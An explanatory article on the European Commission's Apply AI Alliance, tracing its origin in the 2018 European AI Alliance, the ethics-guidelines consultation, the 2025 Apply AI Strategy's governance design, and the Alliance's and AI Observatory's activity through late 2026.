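# The Apply AI Alliance: the European Commission's forum on AI adoption

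## The European AI Alliance, 2018 to 2025

The Apply AI Alliance is a forum where the European Commission collects views from companies, public bodies, researchers and civil society on the use of artificial intelligence in strategic sectors of the European economy. The Commission opened it on 8 October 2025 together with the Apply AI Strategy, a policy paper on increasing the use of AI. To create it, the Commission converted the European AI Alliance, a forum that had existed since June 2018.

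The Commission is the European Union's executive. It carries out EU policy and proposes EU laws, which the European Parliament and the member states' governments amend and adopt. A forum for stakeholders (anyone with an interest in a policy, from a car maker to a trade union) has no formal role in that procedure. Its members can send in papers, answer questions and come to meetings, but the forum only advises, and officials can choose whether to use what they hear.

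The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets duties for AI systems and models according to risk. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the Act and runs policy to promote AI. The Act also set up the AI Board, which consists of representatives of the member states. The Commission treats the Board as the main place for discussing AI with national governments.

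### A forum with an expert group at its head

The Commission announced its plan for the European AI Alliance on 9 March 2018, in its *Call for a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Anyone interested would be able to sign up online. The Commission would pick a small group of experts from applicants to steer the Alliance. They would advise on policy, propose ethics guidelines for AI, and gather the wider membership's views to reflect in their reports. The forum's main way to influence the Commission was through these reports.

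On 14 June 2018 the Commission named 52 experts out of nearly 500 applicants and opened the online platform, according to its *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018). The Commission told new members that officials and experts would use a blog to put questions and draft documents to them, and that members could raise their own topics in a separate discussion area. Members could also add papers to an open library and post events, which moderators checked for relevance. The Commission undertook to consider what members wrote, but not to answer it or act on it.

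The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that membership had passed 2,700 by April 2019. *Artificial intelligence*, a Commission announcement reprinted by PubAffairs Bruxelles, reports more than 4,000 members by October 2020. Both figures count everyone who registered, whether or not they ever wrote anything.

The Commission also held assemblies, the first in Brussels on 26 June 2019, where the expert group presented its policy recommendations, according to the European Commission's invitation to members. More than 500 people took part, according to Connected Automated Driving's *The registration to the second European AI Alliance Assembly are open*. The second took place online on 9 October 2020. The European Commission's event report, *Second European AI Alliance Assembly* (2020), gives 1,900 participants from 52 countries, while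 its event page gives over 1,400 live viewers. The two figures may just have been counted differently. Panellists did most of the talking, though in the opening plenary the audience answered online polls, which the organisers turned into word clouds. The workshops gave people more room to put questions and opinions to the speakers, on subjects including biometric identification, liability and the checking of high-risk systems. A third assembly followed in September 2021, with the Slovenian presidency of the Council of the EU, and the Commission scheduled a fourth for Madrid in November 2023.

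### The consultation on the ethics guidelines

The forum's best documented case of influence is the consultation on the ethics guidelines of the High-Level Expert Group on AI. The group published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* for comment on 18 December 2018. The guidelines were voluntary, and the draft carried a notice that it was not an official Commission position. The experts acknowledged that they disagreed on two points and asked for help. One was how worrying certain uses of AI were, such as covert AI systems and the scoring of citizens. The other was whether to include long-term risks such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could learn any intellectual task a human can.

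Respondents filled in an online form that covered the draft section by section. The first deadline was 18 January 2019, so that the experts could discuss the comments with member states on 22 January. After many requests, the Commission moved the deadline to 1 February (European Commission, *Stakeholder Consultation on Draft AI Ethics Guidelines*, 2018), so the later comments missed that meeting. Three church bodies still complained about the timing and the length, according to the Commission's *Comments from members of the Art.17 Dialogue on the Ethics Guidelines*, which summarises submissions from religious and humanist organisations. Their complaint was reasonable, since the six weeks included Christmas and New Year.

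The European Commission counted comments from 511 organisations, individuals and others. ETNO, the association of European telecoms operators, wanted stronger principles of proportionality and risk. In its *Response to the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge proposed methods that the draft lacked, such as learning from the cybersecurity community.

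The experts met three more times after the deadline, and the final guidelines appeared on 8 April 2019 with a document explaining how the group had handled the feedback. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) gives the fullest account of what changed and why. Nathalie Smuha had coordinated the group inside the Commission and wrote the article in her own name.

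| | Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 | Part played by the comments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Components of "trustworthy AI" | Two: ethical purpose (law and ethics together) and technical robustness | Three: lawful, ethical and robust | Commenters objected that the draft mixed up law and ethics |
| Conflicts between principles | A remark that no set way of resolving them exists | A section on trade-offs; a system should not go ahead in a form for which no acceptable trade-off exists | Commenters asked for guidance |
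| Geographic scope | Trustworthy AI "made in Europe" | All AI applications in Europe, wherever made | Commenters found the draft too narrow |
| Ethical principles | Five, including beneficence ("do good") | Four, without beneficence | Unclear; the experts disagreed about beneficence themselves |
| Requirements for AI systems | Ten | Seven | Unclear |
| Long-term risks such as AGI | A subsection | A footnote | Comments split, as the experts did |

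The first three rows show real effects on the text. The split between law and ethics is the most important, because some commenters feared that companies would offer voluntary ethics as a substitute for regulation. The group set up a small legal task force to go through the document so that it would not be read as supporting this. The group also repeated that the guidelines were not meant to replace or deter legislation.

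The experts reduced the ten requirements to seven mainly by combining them. They merged eight into four pairs (robustness with safety, for example), kept transparency and accountability, and added one on societal and environmental well-being. The addition may owe something to outside comments, since the Conference of European Churches had asked for ecological concerns to rank equally with human well-being. But that request reached the Commission through its separate dialogue with religious and philosophical organisations.

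It is similarly hard to credit the forum for the rest because, as Smuha notes, the consultation was also open to non-members of the European AI Alliance. An unknown share of the 511 would probably have commented on any Commission website. The forum gave them a place to comment and an audience that was already paying attention. The comments had an effect where they agreed, but they conflicted on AGI, and the experts argued about it until the last hour of their last meeting.

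The European Commission endorsed the seven requirements on the day the guidelines came out. It then invited organisations to test the accompanying checklist from June 2019.

### Red lines and the weight of industry

Most of the published criticism from these years concerns the expert group. It is also relevant to the forum, because the group steered the forum and decided what to do with members' comments.

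In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta counted 23 experts from companies among the 52 members, or 26 including industry associations. Four were specialists in ethics, and ten came from organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, a member of the group, told the journalists that it was too industry-dominated. Pachl cited the software company SAP, which had an employee in the group, a trade association representing it, and a member of its supervisory board as the group's chair.

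The dispute also covered the content of the guidelines. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, and Urs Bergmann of the online retailer Zalando were responsible for drafting "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out altogether. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring and the automated identification of people by facial recognition. According to Klöver and Fanta, industry members then pressed for the term "red lines" to be removed, and it was. In slides for a European Parliament event that March, Metzinger (2019) called the guidelines "strongly industry-dominated". But in an article that appears in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he described them as a compromise he was not proud of and still the best text in the world on the subject.

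The experts had dropped the red lines before the public consultation began, which is important for judging the forum. The December draft already presented these uses as "critical concerns", as *The Rules Governing AI Are Being Shaped by Tech Firms* (2021) points out. Members of the European AI Alliance could ask for the red lines to be restored, but the draft they were commenting on no longer included this strongest option. Companies could comment too, and Cornelia Kutterer of Microsoft praised the choice of "concerns" over "red lines" in a public comment on the draft. Microsoft had no seat in the expert group, but its trade association DIGITALEUROPE did.

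DIGITALEUROPE's director general, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, took the opposite view. In DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), she called the group very diverse and the result a breakthrough. Smuha's article comes closest to a reply from the Commission's side. She argues that industry belonged in the group because companies would have to apply the guidelines, and that the group worked by consensus, so no camp could impose its views. Any member could also have written a dissenting opinion, but none did.

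The consensus argument does not fully answer the critics, because consensus stops a camp from forcing its wording on the others but also lets a camp keep wording out, which is what they complained of. Smuha's stronger point is that the most controversial questions often did not divide the group by type of member. Klöver and Fanta's own reporting supports this, since the people who threatened to leave if the section on long-term risks stayed in were two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi.

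### The White Paper and the proposal for the AI Act

In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper on how to promote and regulate AI, setting out policy options ahead of legislation. *The European AI Alliance*, the Commission's history of the forum, reports that the public consultation on the paper drew 1,215 contributions, including 400 position papers. Respondents used an online questionnaire and the forum's channels, but the Commission does not say how many contributions came through each. The forum's second assembly discussed the results that October.

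The Commission is vaguer about the forum's influence here than on the guidelines. Its history credits the consultation with a revision of the EU's Coordinated Plan on AI in April 2021, and adds that the Commission proposed the AI Act "in parallel". The forum has a better claim to influence through the expert group. In June 2019 the group had recommended that the EU consider binding rules for AI systems that significantly affect people's lives, including traceability requirements and advance checks. The Commission describes the White Paper as largely inspired by the group's work.

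Two ethicists from the expert group disagreed. Two months after the White Paper came out, they complained in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts. If they were right, the forum's members lost influence too, since the expert group was their main channel. The proposal of April 2021 did include a short list of prohibited practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, so part of what Metzinger and Bergmann had wanted came back in a binding text. Outsiders cannot tell how much the forum had to do with that.

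### From trustworthy AI to competitiveness

By then the forum had lost its original role because the expert group's mandate had ended. Members were left with sharing good practice, a self-assessment checklist based on the guidelines, and occasional events. The fourth assembly was scheduled for more than two years after the third, with two smaller events in 2022. A copy of the European Commission's page on the forum from 1 April 2025 still refers to the Madrid assembly of November 2023 in the future tense. This suggests that the forum was no longer a priority for the people running it, though it is weak evidence about activity on the platform itself.

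Meanwhile, the Commission's priorities had shifted. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, settling the main question the forum had discussed in its early years. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, delivered a report on European competitiveness that the Commission had requested. He argued that Europe was falling behind the United States in productivity, largely because it was weak in digital technology. He wanted European industry to adopt AI much faster, and he counted the EU's digital rules among the obstacles. The Commission based its economic programme of January 2025, the Competitiveness Compass, on his analysis.

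The AI Continent Action Plan followed in April 2025. Its five pillars are computing infrastructure, data, talent, adoption and trustworthy AI, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Continent Action Plan delivers major milestones*. Trustworthy AI, around which the Commission had built the forum in 2018, was now one of five priorities. In October 2025, the Commission converted the forum into the Apply AI Alliance in its Apply AI Strategy, which belongs to the adoption pillar. It kept the old platform's contents, so posts from 2018 about the expert group's first workshop now appear under the new name on the Commission's site.

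## The Apply AI Strategy of October 2025 and the design of the Alliance

The European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* (2025) is a communication, a paper in which the Commission announces what it intends to do. It creates no legal duties for companies or public bodies. As its starting point, it reports that only 13.5% of businesses in the EU, and 12.6% of small and medium-sized ones, use AI.

The Commission's explanation for this varies by sector. Many small firms fear that AI is too complicated or too expensive for them. Farmers are unsure who is liable when an AI tool goes wrong, and worry about losing control over decisions. Hospitals lack good data, and their staff often lack the skills or the trust to use AI. Uptake statistics show little of this, so it is sensible for the Commission to want a forum where people from each sector can describe what gets in their way.

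### Flagships, AI first and European suppliers

The Strategy has three parts. The longest sets out "flagship" projects for ten industrial sectors, from healthcare to defence, and for the public sector. For example, the Commission plans a network of AI-equipped screening centres for cancer and cardiovascular disease, and a group of cities where self-driving vehicles would carry commuters.

Another part deals with obstacles that the sectors share. More than 250 European Digital Innovation Hubs help local firms with digital technology, and the Commission has refocused them as "Experience Centres for AI". It also plans training for particular jobs, and competitions to develop open frontier models using free time on EU supercomputers. The governance part creates the Alliance and the AI Observatory, which monitors AI uptake and its effects. The package contains no new legislation, as DeHavilland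 Europe's *The Apply AI Strategy and The European Strategy for AI in Science* (2025) points out.

The Commission wants organisations to adopt an "AI first policy", which it has worded in two ways. In the Strategy, it encourages companies and public bodies to integrate AI, building on European solutions, while they evaluate the benefits and risks. On its *Apply AI Strategy* web page, it asks them only to consider AI as a potential solution whenever they make strategic or policy decisions. A hospital that studied an AI tool for sorting emergency patients and decided against it would have followed the web page, but less clearly the Strategy, where the expected result is that the organisation uses AI. Both versions are voluntary, so the difference is one of emphasis.

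The Commission also promotes a "buy European" approach, especially for public bodies, with a focus on open-source software. It argues that hostile states and others could exploit Europe's dependence on foreign AI technology, and that public contracts would help European start-ups grow. It also intends to invite European companies to offer their AI systems through the hubs. The rules on who may attend the Alliance's meetings also favour European organisations.

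### Where the EUR 1 billion comes from

The European Commission says it is "mobilising around EUR 1 billion from its funding programmes" to pay for the Strategy. A footnote lists four of these programmes: Horizon Europe (research), the Digital Europe Programme, EU4Health and Creative Europe. All four existed before the Strategy, so the money comes from the existing EU budget.

Open Future's *Private Investors are Steering Europe’s AI Race* describes this as a habit of announcing a headline number and assembling it from funds already committed. As evidence, it cites the Commission's December 2018 aim to invest at least EUR 1 billion a year in AI, in particular through Horizon Europe and Digital Europe. Open Future is right that the money is not new, but the two sums are not quite comparable, because the 2018 target covered EU investment in AI generally and the 2025 figure covers one strategy.

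Andrea Renda, director of research at the Brussels think tank CEPS, objects that the Strategy has no dedicated budget (CEPS, 2026). Human x AI Europe's *CEPS Launches Task Force on the Apply AI Strategy* (2026) quotes him as writing in February 2026 that it "comes with a lot to do but no budget". CEPS had a reason to stress the problem, since it was recruiting organisations to a fee-paying task force on carrying out the Strategy, but the Commission's own footnote supports him.

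The Strategy has no fund of its own, and the EUR 1 billion comes from programmes that each have their own purposes and calls for proposals. If companies at an Alliance meeting identify a need that falls outside these programmes, the Commission has to find the money elsewhere or wait for the next long-term EU budget. The Commission has proposed a European Competitiveness Fund for that budget, but CEPS (2026), in its prospectus for the task force, calls the link between the Fund and the Strategy unresolved. In the Strategy, the Commission refers to the Fund as future support for advanced AI models and agents, but does not say how much the individual sectors would get.

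### What chapter 4 promises

In chapter 4, "Establishing a single governance mechanism", the Commission says the Alliance aims to maintain a continuous dialogue that gives people in each sector "a way to actively participate in AI policy making".

The most attractive offer in the chapter is "direct access to policy makers", which stakeholders gain by taking part in sectoral workflows. Joining the Alliance only lets them "publicly express their interest in participating" in these workflows. The Commission does not define a workflow in the chapter or say who chooses the participants.

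The Alliance also has some easier tasks. It should direct members to the Commission's other consultations on AI, including those on research and regulation. It should also help suppliers find customers. The Commission gives the example of a developer of compliance tools meeting firms that might buy them. Members can also influence which sectors the Strategy covers, because the Commission intends to keep updating it with their input. The Commission names finance, tourism and e-commerce as possible additions.

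According to the chapter, the AI Office is to host annual gatherings on AI innovation policy, open to all sectors and to relevant academics and civil society organisations. The same sentence includes a commitment to "sectoral boards to discuss and monitor the strategy's implementation". The wording does not make clear whether the AI Office or the gatherings would establish the boards, and the law firm Covington's summary, *European Commission Publishes Apply AI Strategy to Accelerate Sectoral AI Adoption* (2025), has the same ambiguity. The Commission does not specify who would sit on a board, how often it would meet, or what it could do if a flagship fell behind schedule.

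The boards are also missing from the timetable in the annexes to the European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* (2025). The timetable gives target dates of the last quarter of 2025 for the Alliance and the second quarter of 2026 for the AI Observatory.

A subgroup of the AI Board, where national governments are represented, is the main working group on implementing the Strategy, and the Commission keeps the Board informed of what the Alliance does. Companies and civil society have no standing group of their own, which sectoral boards would have given them.

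### Workshops instead of boards

As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that the Commission has set up any sectoral board. The Commission's 2026 pages about the Alliance describe yearly workshops but do not mention boards. *Commission hosts Apply AI Summit to boost Europe’s AI innovation and uptake*, a November 2026 press release for an event marking the Strategy's first year, does not mention them either. A board could exist without publicity, but that would be odd for a body meant to involve the public.

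| | Strategy, October 2025 | Commission's web pages, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meetings on each sector | "Sectoral workflows", without a definition | A yearly workshop, run by the Commission department in charge of the sector |
| Stakeholders' role in monitoring the Strategy | Sectoral boards | None described |
| Annual gathering | Discussion of AI innovation policy, open to all sectors, relevant academics and civil society | Presentation of possible measures; the Commission invites organisations from the Stakeholders' Catalogue |
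| Geographic limit | None stated | European Economic Area and Switzerland, for the Catalogue |

The European Commission says on the Alliance's "About" page that the workshops follow "the process set out in the Apply AI strategy". Chapter 4 of the strategy does not mention workshops, though its vague term "workflows" could include them.

The Commission never defined the boards, so it may consider the workshops to be the boards. But workshop participants report problems and suggest remedies, and they may change from year to year, while a board with fixed members could return to the same flagship every year and ask why it was late. The workshops provide the discussion that the Commission promised, but nothing on its pages replaces the monitoring by outsiders.

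### Two levels of membership

Anyone from any country may join the Alliance, as an individual or on behalf of an organisation. Members can post opinions, papers and recommendations on its platform, label them by sector, and advertise their own events. They also receive the Commission's news on AI. The European AI Alliance offered much the same in 2018.

Participants in the workshops and gatherings must also have an entry in the Stakeholders' Catalogue, which the Commission calls its "phonebook". The catalogue is open to companies, universities, research organisations, public bodies, consultancies, financial institutions, business and consumer associations, civil society organisations, trade unions and employers, and religious or philosophical communities. It is not open to individual citizens, who can write to the Commission through the Alliance but cannot take part in workshops.

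An organisation first requests membership of the European Commission's *Stakeholders' Catalogue*. On the entry page, the person signing up also confirms that they could mobilise their organisation if necessary. The organisation then writes a short post with its name, activities, email address and website. The post's labels should show the organisation's field, its type, and whether it develops or uses AI. In its instructions for the Catalogue, the Commission warns that membership without this post does not count as an expression of interest. On its general policy page, it only encourages organisations to write one, so someone who read only that page could join without posting and never be considered for an invitation.

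The pages also differ on geography. On the policy page, the Catalogue is for organisations "based" in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) or Switzerland. The Alliance's own pages, including the application page, use the stricter word "headquartered". That is probably the working rule, because applicants see it when they sign up. The Commission may have added the restriction late, since a copy of its *Stakeholders' Catalogue* entry page from March 2026 has no geographic condition, while a copy from May does.

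The difference affects large companies most. A hypothetical medical-software company with its headquarters in Boston and 200 employees in Dublin could join the Alliance and post freely. Under the word "based", its Irish office would give it a good case for entering the Catalogue. Under "headquartered", the parent company would be excluded, and the Commission does not explain whether an Irish subsidiary with its own head office would qualify.

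The company could also participate indirectly through a trade association, since business associations may enter the Catalogue and the published rules do not exclude those with some foreign members. DIGITALEUROPE's seat in the High-Level Expert Group gave Microsoft a similar indirect route in 2018. Smaller foreign organisations without such an association have fewer options. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, which commented on the draft ethics guidelines in 2019, could join the Alliance today but could not enter the Catalogue, because the United Kingdom is outside the area. The rule fits the Commission's aim of reducing dependence on foreign suppliers, but it also excludes foreign researchers who are not suppliers from the Catalogue.

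### From a Catalogue entry to a policy measure

Once an organisation is in the Catalogue, it waits for the Commission to contact it. If it is invited, it goes to a workshop on its sector and describes how it uses AI, what the obstacles are and what might help. The department that runs the workshop passes this input to the AI Office. The two then work out possible measures together, and the AI Office presents them at its annual gathering.

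The Commission writes in its instructions for the Catalogue that workshop input "feeds directly into policies", but on the "About" page it writes that the AI Office uses this input "to inform possible policy measures". The second description is more believable, because officials have to choose between conflicting requests and any measure that requires a law also needs approval from the Parliament and the member states.

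In an invented example, a firm in Porto with 15 employees sells software that predicts which hospital patients will need intensive care. It wants hospitals across the EU to keep their records in a common format so that it can sell outside Portugal. A patients' association in Ghent wants hospitals to keep checking such software after installing it, and wants patients to have a legal right to refuse its use in their care.

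The firm and the association both qualify for the Catalogue and write their posts. The firm labels itself a healthcare company that develops AI. The association has trouble with the last label because it represents people on whom hospitals use AI, but doesn't develop or use AI itself. Officials who search the Catalogue for developers and users could miss the association.

The Commission's health department then decides what kind of workshop to hold and whom to invite. The 17 sector dialogues that the Commission held to prepare the Strategy give some idea of how it might choose. The annexes list nine as "open to all", which drew between 100 and 800 people, and eight as "experts only", which drew between 10 and 30. Healthcare had one of each, an open dialogue with about 200 people in March 2025 and a meeting of about 30 experts in June. Both the firm and the association would probably get into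 a workshop like the one in March. For one like June's, officials would have to decide who counts as an expert on hospital software, and they might think of the firm before the association.

If both attend, the AI Office and the health department then decide which requests to pursue. Some are much easier to grant than others. The firm's request fits an existing action, because the Commission already plans to fund better health data by the end of 2027. The association's request for continued checks also fits, because the Commission plans guidelines for hospitals that cover monitoring after installation. A right to refuse would need new legislation. The officials could pass the idea on or leave it out of their proposals, in which case the association would find out at the gathering, if it was invited.

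An organisation can follow every instruction and still have no effect, as is normal for a consultation. But requests that match what the Commission already intends to do are more likely to succeed, because they need no new law or money.

### Votes, seats and replies

The Commission has published no voting procedure for the Alliance. Members cannot adopt a common position or block a measure, and workshops have no formal power over the AI Office's actions.

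The Commission has also reserved no seats for patients, workers, small firms or anyone else. Officials can still put together a mixed group, as they did in July 2025, when the Commission brought together about 20 chief executives and representatives of consumers and employees for a high-level meeting on the coming Strategy. No published rule requires it to do the same for a workshop.

The Commission has also published no criteria for choosing between organisations in the Catalogue. It warns that "logistics or audience" may limit participation, wording that covers a lack of space but also almost any other reason for leaving an organisation out. It has accepted no duty to respond to members, whereas in 2018 it at least undertook to consider what members of the European AI Alliance wrote.

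There is a reasonable case for such loose rules. A firm with 15 employees needs only one short post to sign up. By contrast, the CEPS task force, which also hopes to feed recommendations into the Alliance, charges its participants. If seats were reserved, they would probably go to established associations with staff in Brussels. The Commission can also bring in a new sector without changing anyone's mandate.

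This design makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the Commission is listening to a fair range of people. Journalists could count the company representatives in the High-Level Expert Group because the Commission had named its members. The Alliance is not led by such a group, so a similar count would need an attendance list from every workshop. Published selection criteria would help more than votes or seats, since the Commission can narrow the range of views through its invitations, before anyone has spoken. Without published criteria, an organisation that never hears back cannot tell whether the workshop was full, its own expertise was unsuitable, or officials preferred to hear from someone else.

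## What the Alliance and the AI Observatory have done, October 2025 to December 2026

The Commission opened the Alliance on schedule, the day it published the Strategy. It wrote in *Commission launches the Apply AI Alliance to shape European AI policies* that the forum would ensure that policy actions are "grounded in real-world needs".

The Commission began by explaining the Strategy in a series of live webinars. The first took place on 12 November 2025, according to *Apply AI Strategy aims to boost AI adoption in education and healthcare* by EPR, a European network of organisations that provide services to people with disabilities. EPR's *European Commission publishes webinars on the Apply AI Strategy* reports that the first two recordings were a fireside chat about the Strategy and a session on healthcare and pharmaceuticals. The series was also to cover skills, investment and other matters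 common to the sectors. Webinars like these mainly inform the audience. The Alliance depends on its workshops to get information from hospitals and factories to officials.

### Workshops without a public record

There is no public record of any sectoral workshop since the Alliance opened, such as a date, an attendance figure or a report. The European Commission's *Apply AI Alliance* web page still refers to the workshops in the future tense.

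The best evidence that any sectoral workshops took place is one sentence in a notice of 19 May 2026. The European Commission (2026) wrote that a study of AI uptake had served as a baseline for "the sectoral workshops organised as part of the Strategy". That study, *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), covers agriculture, health, manufacturing and mobility, and itself draws partly on "dedicated workshops". So the Commission may have meant new workshops, workshops it was still preparing, or the meetings it held in 2025 before the Strategy came out.

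The European Commission documented at least some of those earlier meetings much better. Its *Workshop on AI in mobility and transport* reports on a meeting of 5 February 2025, which the digital and transport departments organised together for almost 400 people. The Commission also promised sector reports summarising the outcomes of an online workshop on the environment held that April.

Small meetings of invited experts may have taken place since then without any public record. An organisation in the Stakeholders' Catalogue that has heard nothing therefore cannot tell whether its sector has had a workshop.

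The size of the Catalogue is also unknown. The European Commission describes it as a "private group" and gives no membership figure or breakdown by sector or type of organisation on the entry page. It did publish membership totals for the European AI Alliance. A total for the Catalogue would be more informative, because it would count only organisations that want an invitation. Members could probably make a rough count by browsing the entries by sector, but outsiders can't check whether software suppliers outnumber hospitals or trade unions.

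### The AI Observatory's tasks and its forerunner

The Alliance is meant to get its evidence from the AI Observatory. In the Strategy, the Commission tasked the Observatory with developing indicators of AI uptake and of AI's effects on each sector, including on the labour market. The Observatory is also supposed to support the workshops. For one on farming, for example, it could show which kinds of farm use AI and which don't, so that participants could spend their time discussing why.

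Another task is to do the preparatory work for a target for public and private investment in AI. Luxinnovation, Luxembourg's innovation agency, describes this work as part of the Digital Decade, the EU's programme of digital targets for 2030. According to the OECD, the EU's Coordinated Plan on AI already sets a target of at least EUR 20 billion a year in combined public and private investment by 2030.

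Much of this monitoring began before the Strategy. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, ran a project called AI Watch that mapped which companies and research organisations worked on AI, where they were and what they did. AI Watch also compared national AI strategies, calculated the EU's share of the robotics market and estimated AI investment in Europe. Its index for 2021 had 22 indicators in five groups: the global landscape, industry, research and development, technology, and society.

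The Centre still does some of this work. The European Commission's *AI uptake* page describes monitoring by sector, with education and research as examples, that builds on AI Watch's methods. The Commission has since changed the page's heading from "AI Watch" to "Scientific AI Hub", but has not explained how the Hub and the Observatory will divide the work. The clearest additions in the Observatory's remit are supplying a stakeholder forum with evidence and doing the preparatory work for a new investment target.

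### Measuring investment in AI

Under an agreement, the Commission and the OECD have produced a method for estimating public and private investment in AI, for each member state and for the EU as a whole. The Commission says the Observatory will use it.

The measure therefore covers both government and company spending, and it allows comparisons between countries. The Commission's announcement does not list the kinds of spending that qualify, and the choice could change the result a great deal. If a car maker buys welding robots that use AI to inspect their own work, the whole price could count as AI investment, or only the software. A hospital's yearly subscription to an American AI service is harder to classify, because it increases the use of AI in Europe but the supplier may do all its development elsewhere. With a broad definition, the EU could reach EUR 20 billion a year without much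 new activity.

AI Watch estimated investment differently, so if the Observatory's first total is higher than AI Watch's last one, some of the difference may come from the change of method. The Commission could deal with this by publishing estimates from both methods for the same year.

### A late start

The Commission's target date for the Observatory was the second quarter of 2026. On 19 May, halfway through that quarter, it still called the Observatory "upcoming". It later described the Observatory in the Alliance's news section as "a new initiative" to "monitor and boost" the use of AI in important sectors. In the Commission's news list, this item appears between one about the AI Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July, and one about an event series opening on 14 October. If the list is in date order, the Commission posted the item between late July and mid-October, and the Observatory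 probably missed its target by a few months at most.

The Commission has not announced an exact starting date for the Observatory or said who runs it. The Joint Research Centre would be an obvious choice because of its work on AI Watch, but that is a guess. There is no sign of any publication under the Observatory's name as of early December 2026.

For now, the main figures on uptake come from surveys of businesses and individuals by Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. The latest results are in *The use of artificial intelligence technologies in the European Union* (2026). The share of businesses with at least ten employees that use AI rose from 8.1% in 2023 to 20% in 2025, according to a summary by the Italian telecoms company Gruppo TIM, *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026). Denmark had the highest share at 42%, and Italy had 16.4%.

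The EU figure is well above the 13.5% that the Commission cited in the Strategy. The Strategy is unlikely to have caused the increase, since it only came out in October 2025. The Observatory could also fill a gap in Eurostat's headline share, in which a firm that drafts letters with a chatbot counts the same as one that runs its production line with AI.

The phrase "monitor and boost" is a little worrying, because a body that has to increase uptake has a reason to choose indicators that make uptake look good, even if its staff are careful. A published method and an operator outside the departments that promote AI would reduce this risk. The Commission has not yet said whether the Observatory will have either.

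### A separate body for jobs?

A proposal from October 2026 suggests that the Observatory has not yet satisfied people who want to know how AI affects employment. *The EU Needs Dedicated Capacity to Track AI's Impact on Jobs* (Goodger and Wierzbicka, 2026), published in the online magazine Social Europe, argues for a new unit in the Commission's employment department. The unit would be a counterpart to the United Kingdom's AI Economics Institute and would publish live dashboards instead of occasional reports. It would work with the AI Office and with Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training.

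The proposal draws on a workshop that two research organisations, the European Policy Centre and the Open Markets Institute, held in Brussels in June. Economists, civil servants and people from civil society ranked the signals that the EU should follow. They gave the highest priority to four:

- vacancies for junior staff, which could fall before firms dismiss anyone;
- exposure to AI, and actual use of it, in each occupation;
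- changes in the structure of firms that result from AI;
- the labour share of GDP, meaning the part of national income that goes to workers.

Participants also warned about poor data. Analysts often treat a job's exposure to AI as a measure of the risk that it will disappear, though a translator whose work is highly exposed might translate more. Adoption figures rely on what people and businesses report about themselves. AI companies hold better data on actual use, but they benefit when everyone assumes that AI at work is inevitable. Goodger and Wierzbicka therefore want the law to require these companies to give researchers access to that data.

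All this overlaps with the Observatory's remit, and a new unit would be hard to justify if the Observatory were already producing such evidence. The Commission has likewise committed to a high-level expert group on AI and the labour market, whose tasks include finding better tools for monitoring and early warning.

The employment department has less reason than the digital department to want uptake to rise, which is a good argument for putting the work there. But the Observatory, the expert group and the new unit would then all be working on the same question, and probably competing for the same few specialists. Access to data seems more important than the choice of department. The Strategy creates no legal duties, so the Observatory cannot use it to make an AI company hand over usage figures. A new unit would have the same problem until the EU passed a law.

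### The Innovation Month and the Apply AI Summit

The Commission's most visible activity was the first AI Innovation Month, which it organised with Ireland, then holder of the presidency of the Council of the EU, from 14 October to 17 November 2026. The Commission's *European AI Innovation Month* page lists three main events: an International AI Summit in Dublin on 14 October, an AI in Science Summit the next day, and the Apply AI Summit in Brussels on 17 November. Partner organisations held smaller events across Europe, and an online exhibition linked the summits.

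The day before the Apply AI Summit, the European Commission expected nearly 1,000 people in Brussels and another 2,500 on an online platform that ran until 20 November. The Commission does not seem to have published a final attendance figure.

The draft programme on the European Commission's *Apply AI Summit* page listed 16 sessions of 45 minutes, run four at a time, so nobody could attend more than four in person. Ten were about particular sectors, from energy and farming to defence. The others covered frontier AI, cybersecurity, robotics, the AI Act and innovation, the workforce, and AI safety. Some sessions likely to interest the same people were held at the same time. The healthcare session clashed with the one on the AI Act, and the workforce session clashed with the one on AI safety.

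Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, was due to give three start-ups the first Apply AI Startup Award, for which ten finalists pitched their products. The award is the only new decision in the Commission's advance material, which contains no new policy measures.

It is less clear whether the summit was the annual gathering at which the AI Office is supposed to present measures based on the workshops. The timing was right, the summit covered most of the Strategy's sectors, the AI Office's logo was on the banner, and the Commission has not announced any other event that would fit. The Commission also wrote that the discussions would help carry out the Strategy.

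But the Commission did not call the summit the gathering, and the draft agenda has no session on workshop results or resulting measures. People applied for a place through an open registration page, whereas the Commission invites organisations from the Catalogue to the gathering. The summit probably took the gathering's place in the calendar without serving the gathering's main purpose. If there were few workshops or none, the AI Office would have had little to present anyway.

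The AI Board met the next day. The Commission has committed to keeping the Board regularly informed of the Alliance's activities, but its summary of the discussion, *AI Board holds its tenth meeting*, mentions the summit and not the Alliance or the Observatory. The summary is short, so this is only weak evidence that nobody raised them.

### Two other routes to the Commission

At the same meeting, the Board heard from Jim Hagemann Snabe, whom the Commission had appointed in June 2026 as its special envoy for industrial AI. On 30 November, less than six months after his appointment, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen received a blueprint with ten proposals for increasing the use of AI. Each has a goal for 2030 and steps for the next twelve months (Vyggo, *Europe must accelerate to catch up in AI*, 2026). One aim is to raise Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15%.

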